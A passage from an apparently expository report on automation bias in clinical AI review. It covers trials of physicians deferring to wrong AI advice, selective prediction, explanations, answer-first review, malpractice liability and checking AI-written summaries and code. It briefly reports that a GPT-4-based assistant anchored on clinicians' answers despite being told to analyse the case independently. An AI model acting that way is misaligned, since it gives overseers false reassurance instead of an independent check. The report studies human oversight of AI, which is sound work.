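The 73.3% is an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with unaltered advice. If the second group matched the first group's score of about 85% on the unaltered cases, it scored about 62% on the altered ones. The same calculation for the first-listed diagnosis also gives about 62%. So the physicians probably reached the right diagnosis in around six in ten of the cases where the AI was wrong. That is much better than the mammogram readers did, but a loss of more than 20 points is still serious.

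The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians given the same altered suggestions might have scored 60%, which would mean the course helped a great deal, or 73%, which would mean it did nothing. The results do show that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong suggestions.

As with the mammograms, the comparison is between wrong and right advice, and right advice can help a lot. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that in another trial by his team, 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The two trials used different cases, so their scores can't be compared directly. But physicians given wrong advice in the 44-physician trial probably scored lower partly because they didn't have the help of right advice, not only because the wrong advice misled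 them.

Bihorac describes a larger American study from 2023 in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided.

### The 7% figure from pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower number in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates on the same images with predictions from a working AI system. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

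The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. They recorded automation bias only when a participant answered correctly without AI, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct prediction led a participant to correct a wrong first answer.

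The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the participant's first answer was wrong. Under this definition, automation bias was impossible in either case, so the rate would be higher if the researchers had divided only by the assessments in which the participant first answered correctly and the AI's prediction was wrong.

The 25% threshold also misses a good deal of change in the estimates. Suppose 60% of the cells in an image are tumour cells and a pathologist correctly estimates 60%. The AI then predicts 30%, and she revises her estimate to 45%. Her estimate is now 15 points too low, but it is still above 25%, so she doesn't count as having shown automation bias.

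By another of the study's measures, participants moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's figure. This probably overstates the AI's influence, because the measure counts any change in an estimate, even one away from the AI's figure. Also, no participants repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much estimates drift in two weeks anyway. Drift could also explain some of the 38 reversals, particularly on images close to the threshold.

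Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without it. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Overall, the AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

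Rosbach and colleagues also thought that the pathologists were reluctant to accept a prediction that contradicted their first view, whether or not it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a trial in which something similar may have happened. Fifty American physicians worked through difficult vignettes, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why access to the model helped the physicians so little. Some may have written poor prompts, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that didn't fit their first impression, an error that differs from automation bias but also leads to wrong diagnoses.

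### One doctor, four rates

The same behaviour can produce very different rates, depending on which cases are counted. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone would get 15 of those 20 right. After seeing the AI's answers, she switches from the right answer to the AI's wrong one in six of those 15 cases. She has switched in 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases the AI got wrong, and 40% of the cases the AI got wrong that she would have got right alone.

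| What the researcher reports | Rate |
|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, as a share of all 100 cases | 6% |
| Right answers abandoned, as a share of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong | 30% |
| Right answers abandoned, as a share of the 15 she would have got right | 40% |
| Final answers that match the AI's error, as a share of the 20 | 30% to 55% |

Rosbach's 7% is a rate of the first type. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, used the definition in the last row, which counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That definition can include up to five more errors here, because the doctor might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

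The first rate is the product of three numbers: how often the AI is wrong, how often the doctor would have been right in those cases, and how often she then defers to the AI. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases and the other two numbers stayed the same, the rate would fall from 6% to 0.6%, although she would be no more vigilant. An organisation that wants to measure its reviewers' vigilance should therefore look at the third rate. But it can't assume that this rate will stay the same as the AI improves, since people may check less when they rarely find errors.

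The rates also depend on how difficult the case is. Wrong advice has little effect on a doctor who can plainly see the right answer, and it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one if the doctor would have been wrong anyway. The work needed to check the advice matters too. A physician can look through a vignette for a muscle test in seconds, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested BI-RADS rating has to judge the whole image again.

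Doctors who change their minds after seeing an AI's output are not always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a rating gave two reasons about equally often: the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, or they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence in a rating, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

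### Hiding or labelling doubtful predictions

Since training and experience protect only partly, some designers have tried changing what the AI displays. One option is selective prediction, in which the system withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves the person to decide alone. Developers have usually assessed this with simulations that assume people who receive no prediction act as they would without the AI.

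*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. The vignettes described real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system replaced doubtful predictions with a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The figures below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was doubtful.

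| Measure | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The missed-treatment rate was no higher than when clinicians saw the doubtful predictions, but it was 11 points higher than when they worked without AI, so the assumption behind the simulations was wrong. The 5-point recovery in accuracy is also uncertain, because the researchers compared each AI condition with unaided work but did not compare the AI conditions with each other.

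The clinicians seem to have treated the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether it was present or absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the condition without one. In exploratory results, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause.

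An AI that misses something can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they had an AI system that failed to flag them. The test set had an unusually high number of AI errors. AI-written documents can mislead in the same way when they leave out a fact, because the reader sees nothing to question.

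Selective prediction would probably work less well in a hospital than it did in the study. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, then withheld a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some errors and withhold more correct predictions.

Another approach is to leave the suggestion visible but attach a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up by Qazi's team, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion. The ratings were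 averages from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the likelier cause, because it marked which suggestions to doubt, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case. The debiasing checklists that failed on heart tracings also gave the same warning every time. But if all three models behind the traffic light share the first model's mistake, the reviewer sees a green light next to a wrong answer.

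### Reasoning or a list of alternatives

Developers can also have an AI system explain its suggestions, in the hope that a reviewer will notice when an explanation makes no sense. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first kind gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third gave a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans.

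| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the last column shows how often radiologists adopted the first diagnosis when it was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, which was also significantly larger than the gain from the list.

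Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and its first choice was least accurate when it made a list, so the groups of radiologists didn't get equally good advice. The step-by-step group kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was then 94% with reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 78% without AI. Leaving out the other cases makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes many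 in which the format could have made a difference.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful. As with the SLOW tool, asking the users would not have revealed which version worked best.

Other kinds of explanation have helped little. In the 2023 study of 457 clinicians, highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the biased AI had used recovered hardly any of the lost accuracy. Highlighting gives clinicians no argument to check, and even a written argument may not be the real reason for the model's answer.

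### Having the AI supply the differential

The weak result for lists matters because asking an AI system for alternatives seems like an obvious way to prevent premature closure, and it would spare the reviewer the hardest part of deliberate reflection. A list can help if it contains the correct diagnosis. Kämmer's students improved by 26 points when their checklist did and lost about six when it didn't. GPT-4's lists contained the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases. At the students' rates, the radiologists would have gained about 20 points on average, but they gained only 2.5.

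The radiologists were experts rather than students and had less room to improve, but the order of the list may also have mattered. Kämmer's 17 diagnoses were a general list of causes of breathlessness. GPT-4's five were specific to the patient and ranked, so the radiologists could treat the first as a recommendation, and they mostly did. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. To recognise it there, a reader has to weigh the evidence for each option, and the students in Dublin and Berlin often failed to do this even with diagnoses they had written down themselves.

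A list may also discourage people from looking beyond it. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on fault trees (diagrams that break a problem into possible causes), which suggests that people are more likely to overlook missing causes when the diagram already names several.

So an AI-supplied differential is useful mainly for raising a possibility the reviewer would not have thought of, and she still has to compare the possibilities herself. It might help more if the AI left the options unranked and listed the findings for and against each one, or if the reviewer saw it only after recording her own answer. Spitzer's experiment tested neither design, and the radiologists' results are a reason to test either one before relying on it.

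### Liability for overriding the AI

Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in this case and 78.7% in a similar case of missed lung cancer, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

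Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Real juries also hear witnesses and deliberate, and few real cases have yet tested the question. Still, these results give radiologists a reason to accept whatever the AI flags. When they correctly override a false alarm, they aren't sued, but nobody notices either. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, although *Augmentation or erosion?* classes this as an untested hypothesis. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

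The way a radiologist works may also offer some protection. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another missed brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* (2026) reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault if he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% if he had looked at it twice. He missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors credited him for the extra look itself.

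## Making the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's result has her own opinion to compare with it. Answer-first review requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. It is the closest that AI review comes to the cognitive forcing doctors have tried, because the software can hide the AI's answer until she does so, which keeps her from skipping the step. She may still enter a careless judgement.

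The reviewer inspects the evidence and commits to an answer and a level of confidence before seeing the AI's answer, then reconciles the two. Suppose an AI system suggests that the lawyer with abdominal pain has recurrent prostate cancer. A doctor who reads this first may take the patient's irregular liver as a sign of cancer. If she has already written "cirrhosis, 70% sure", she has to resolve the disagreement, which gives her a reason to ask whether cancer would explain the spider naevi.

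### What answering first can achieve

In the earlier example, the doctor's AI system was wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and she would have got 15 of those 20 right alone. Suppose she would also get 64 of the other 80 right alone. Her score without the AI would then be 79, against the AI's 80. If she answers first, the two will disagree in at least 31 cases, made up of 15 where only she is right and 16 where only the AI is.

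Settling all 31 correctly would raise her score to 95. Always keeping her own answer would leave it at 79, and always switching to the AI's would give her 80. So answering first shows her which cases to recheck, but any gain depends on how well she settles the disagreements. In the remaining five cases, she and the AI are both wrong, and if they made the same mistake, their agreement will look like confirmation.

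The earlier steps can fail too. A reviewer who knows that an answer is coming may only glance at the evidence. If she commits to a wrong answer, she may then defend it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. The reviewer should be able to use her stated confidence to decide when to hold firm, but it may be a poor guide, as it was for the students who diagnosed skin images.

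### The first forcing designs for AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing from medicine into research on AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

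The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
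|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw its suggestion immediately, but still much less often than people with no AI. Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the meals, which suggests that it also made people less willing to take good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing.

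The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the published figures pool them. The experiment therefore supports forcing in general, but it can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But the average preference for an immediate suggestion was slight (3.78 against 3.62 on a five-point scale) and could be due to chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, predicts that professionals will put up with such friction when the stakes are high, but that people doing routine work will abandon systems that demand effort. The second prediction would apply to much of the work of checking AI output, which is often routine.

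Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They split participants at the median and looked at meals where the AI was wrong. The strictest measure of accuracy required participants to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On that measure, cognitive forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed effortful thinking more. In the other half, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

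However, the two halves improved about equally at removing the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Whether people who enjoy thinking benefit more therefore depends on the measure. They were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than an immediate suggestion.

### A trial where answering first helped

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested answer-first review separately from other kinds of forcing. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom situations, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it.

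One task described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. A trainee could spot the error by rereading the description. Half of the 12 recommendations contained a similar error.

| Trainees | Plan and reason both correct, AI wrong | Plan and reason both correct, AI right | Copied the wrong recommendation in full |
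|---|---|---|---|
| Answered first | 53.5% | 65.2% | 25.8% |
| Saw the AI first | 37.3% | 66.2% | 46.8% |

Trainees who saw wrong AI advice before answering did worse than those with no AI, but trainees who answered first did about as well as those with no AI, so answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm. Extra time doesn't explain this, because the group that saw the AI's advice first spent somewhat longer on the tasks.

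When the AI was right, answering first made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of around ten percentage points. Two other weaknesses are that the same seven experts decided which answers were correct and vetted the recommendations, and that everyone did the tasks in the same order. Two weeks later, the trainees worked through six new scenarios without AI, and the groups did not differ reliably.

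### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A medical experiment published in November 2026 had a less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

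Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half listened first, recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Everyone could replay the sounds as often as they liked.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had set its answers themselves. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

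Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, the answer-first group scored 52% and the group that saw the AI first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

That gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The change in accuracy over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but individual scores varied so much that the 12-point gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance. The groups also scored about the same over the whole experiment, so the answer-first group probably did slightly better in some earlier block.

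The answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. Those who switched had inspected the evidence and committed to an answer, then went wrong when reconciling it with the AI's.

Their confidence ratings suggest why. Participants became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers stayed as accurate as before. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. They seem to have taken repeated disagreement with the AI as a sign that their own hearing was at fault, which is understandable if they believed the AI was right 96% of the time.

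Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative. Listening to forty similar sounds might lower anyone's confidence, and the study had no group working without AI to test this. But if the explanation is right, a confidence rating won't protect a correct answer, because the AI's errors lower the rating too.

Few participants realised that anything had changed. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%), three in each group, volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had, including ten who had seen the AI's answer first and eight who had answered first. Recording your own answer 40 times evidently doesn't make it easy to notice how often the AI disagrees.

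The design limits how far these results apply elsewhere. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the change. The last block combined AI errors with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Many participants were students or residents, although experience made no difference to the results. Real malfunctions may also be subtler than a fall to zero, and a doctor with a real patient would have more information than a heart sound.

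### Why the results differ

Nobody has tested why answering first helped the trainee teachers but not the participants listening to heart sounds. One likely reason is that the AI's recommendation to the teachers contained an argument, which they could compare with the description of the classroom. The heart-sound system output only "normal" or "abnormal", so a participant who disagreed could replay the sound but had no reasoning to examine. The claim of 96% accuracy probably also made the heart-sound participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, and Yan reports no such claim in the teaching experiment.

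Other forcing designs also have mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) gave people only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in tasks such as correcting grammar and finding the shortest path through a network.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without any protection, they followed its steering 72% of the time. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 54%. When they had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not reliably different from either of the other two rates. The paper also cites Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who found that cognitive forcing did not reduce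 the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

These experiments differed in what they made people do. Someone who writes a response to a warning has already read what the chatbot said, whereas answer-first review collects the person's judgement before the AI can influence it. The writing task's failure is therefore weak evidence about answering first, but it does suggest that extra effort alone doesn't protect people.

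### When the AI sees the human's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if clinicians answer before or after an AI that was usually right. Seventy American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. They named possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps, a process much like deliberate reflection.

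Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 worked out their own answers with ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both workflows, the system could produce a table showing where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
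| Clinicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| The same clinicians, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently a rounded median.) The 75% comes from the answer-first group's initial answers, not from a separate group without AI. Some of the group's seven-point gain could therefore come from taking a second look, although second looks at vignettes without guidance have raised scores by only about two points.

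The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Consulting the AI raised the scores of those who answered first on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

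The researchers planted no errors, so this trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. With a good AI, the bigger danger is ignoring correct advice, and the answer-first group may have done a little of that. Answering first added little time (688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for the other group), and the difference could be due to chance. But all the clinicians had to write out a full answer anyway, so answering first would add much more time for a reviewer who would otherwise just approve the output.

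The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each workflow, matched by vignette, and compared the AI's analyses with diagnoses that clinicians had written before seeing any AI output. The AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the clinician's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

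The sample is small, and the researchers made this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss. The AI in effect anchored on the human's answer, as people anchor on the AI's.

A second opinion is useful only if it can disagree, and an AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may be less likely to disagree with it. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 cases. An AI that worked independently would repeat her mistake in four of them and challenge her in the other 16. If the AI sees her answer and then repeats her mistake in ten, it challenges her in only ten and falsely reassures her in the rest. She has followed the answer-first procedure correctly, but she can no longer treat the AI's agreement as confirmation.

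The reviewer and the AI therefore each have to answer before seeing the other's answer. The simplest way to do this is to run the AI on the evidence alone and save its answer where the reviewer can't see it until she has committed to her own. The AI can then compare the two answers in a separate request. A reviewer who opens a chat by writing "I think this is cirrhosis, do you agree?" has already lost much of the benefit.

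The trial showed that telling the AI to ignore the human's answer is a weaker remedy. Redelmeier (2025) reports a similar problem with general warnings. Reminding a language model to keep cognitive biases in mind made its answers 50% longer and led it to mention such biases more than 100 times as often, but reduced the bias in its medical recommendations by only 6.9%. Debiasing checklists have had much the same result with doctors.

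Even an AI that never sees the reviewer's answer may depend on her in other ways. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI-assisted system. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, who chose the view that the AI analysed. Similarly, a reviewer who picks which documents to give an AI may pass on her blind spots.

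### Two standards for successful oversight

Whether these trials count as successes depends on what oversight is supposed to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone.

| Trial | Person with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
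| Heart sounds, AI 90% reliable | 81% | No | No shortfall reported |
| Heart sounds, AI 60% or 50% reliable | Above the AI | Yes | No |
| Heart sounds, AI always wrong | 58% | Yes | No |
| Vignettes, AI first | 85% | No (AI scored 87%) | Yes (75% unaided) |
| Vignettes, answer first | 82% | No (AI scored 87%) | Yes (75% unaided) |

The clinicians' lower accuracy compared with GPT-4 could be due to chance, but the results do not show that they improved on it. None of the conditions clearly met both standards.

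Each standard is easy to meet in some circumstances. When the AI is always wrong, beating it means little, because tossing a coin for each heart sound would have done so. When the AI is very good, doing no worse than an unaided person is easy, because a clinician who copied GPT-4 without reading the case would have scored about 87%. A better average can also hide worse performance when the AI is wrong. The people choosing ingredients did better with AI and forcing than without AI across all the meals (57% against 42%), but much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong (27% against 49%).

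An organisation therefore needs to decide what its reviewers are for. If they are meant to limit the damage when the AI fails, the comparison with unaided people matters most, especially in cases where the AI is wrong. If they are meant to improve on an AI that already works well, they have to outperform the AI working alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's results over many patients, are better placed to notice a malfunction than a busy physician.

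Answer-first review can help with that tracking whether or not it improves decisions, because when people see the AI's answer first, nobody can tell what they would have answered alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the correct answers that clinicians abandon and the errors they fix. In Yan's experiment, the answer-first trainees changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 10% of the tasks with wrong advice, and a wrong answer to a correct one in 20% of the tasks with good advice.

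These counts don't show whether answering first is better. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), for example, compared the decisions of 50 American physicians before and after AI advice. The trial randomised whether the patient in a video was a white man or a Black woman, not when the advice appeared.

An organisation could ask reviewers for a first answer on a random sample of outputs, which would take far less of their time than giving one every time. But if reviewers are more careful on those outputs than on the rest, the sample will overstate how vigilant they usually are.

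## Applying the clinical procedures to AI-written text, code and agent actions

A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, and a vignette usually has one correct diagnosis, but much AI output requires many separate judgments. Someone reviewing a discharge summary, which tells the patient and the next doctor what happened in hospital, might have to check 40 statements for errors and also notice whether anything important is missing.

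Low error rates add up over a long document. Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, evaluated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found rates of about 1.5% for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) and about 3.5% for omissions. If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, a 40-sentence note has a 45% chance of containing at least one. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of summaries by GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and omissions in 47%. Only a third of the summaries had no errors.

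A reviewer who has found one error can't assume it was the only one, whereas a doctor can stop once she has the right diagnosis. A reviewer who catches each error with probability *d* will catch all *k* errors in a document with probability *d*^*k*. If she catches 80% of errors, she will fully correct a document with three errors only about half the time.

### Replacing "what else could this be?"

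The doctor treating the lawyer with abdominal pain could answer "what else could this be?" with "cirrhosis". The question doesn't mean much when a reviewer asks it about a page of text, such as an AI-written summary of the lawyer's hospital stay, so the reviewer needs questions about particular parts of the text.

| What the reviewer is checking | Specific question | What she needs to answer it |
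|---|---|---|
| A statement, such as "PSA normal" | Which test result supports this? | The laboratory record |
| Possible omissions | What must the next doctor know, and is it all here? | The full chart |
| Code | What result would show that this is wrong? | The specification and a way to run the code |
| An agent's next action | What will this change, and can anyone undo it? | The exact command and the state of the system |

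If nobody measured the lawyer's PSA, asking the first question reveals the error immediately, while a general reminder to be careful might not. For the second question, the reviewer has to start from the chart, not the draft.

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides checking an AI-written medical answer into three steps. The physician confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the claim, then that the AI has interpreted them properly, and finally that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is easy, but the third may require the physician to redo most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

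When reviewing code, it is useful to ask what result would reveal an error. Suppose a program charges insurance customers for part of a year by dividing the annual premium by 365 and multiplying by the number of days insured. A customer whose premium is £730 a year owes £2 a day, and every test in an ordinary year gives the right answer. In a leap year, a customer insured for all 366 days would owe £732 for a £730 policy. A reviewer who asks what would happen in a leap year can find the error in a minute, provided she knows that the insurer wants the premium divided by the actual number of days in the year.

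*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used this kind of bug to test AI reviewers. In every run, Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Detection of bugs that broke a business rule, such as the 365-day divisor, ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how well the reviewer could infer the rule from the code. People reviewing code without a specification presumably have the same difficulty.

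### Emergency discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial that measured which errors doctors catch in real work. Researchers randomly split 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department into two groups. Doctors prepared one group's discharge documents using the standard template, and a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

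| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

These are small numbers, and several errors may have come from the same document or doctor, but the gap is large. A plausible reason is that a doctor who has just seen a child will notice a symptom she doesn't remember. A wrongly expanded abbreviation often reads naturally, so she has to check the chart to catch it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI system in African primary care that read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". That mistake would startle most readers, but many abbreviations have two sensible meanings.

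If a document contained one error of each kind, and the doctor's chances of catching them were independent, she would correct both about 22% of the time. The hospital would not have learned this by counting edits, since doctors changed 83% of the drafts.

The missed errors seem to have done little harm. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well. The trial took place in one hospital and did not track the children's later health.

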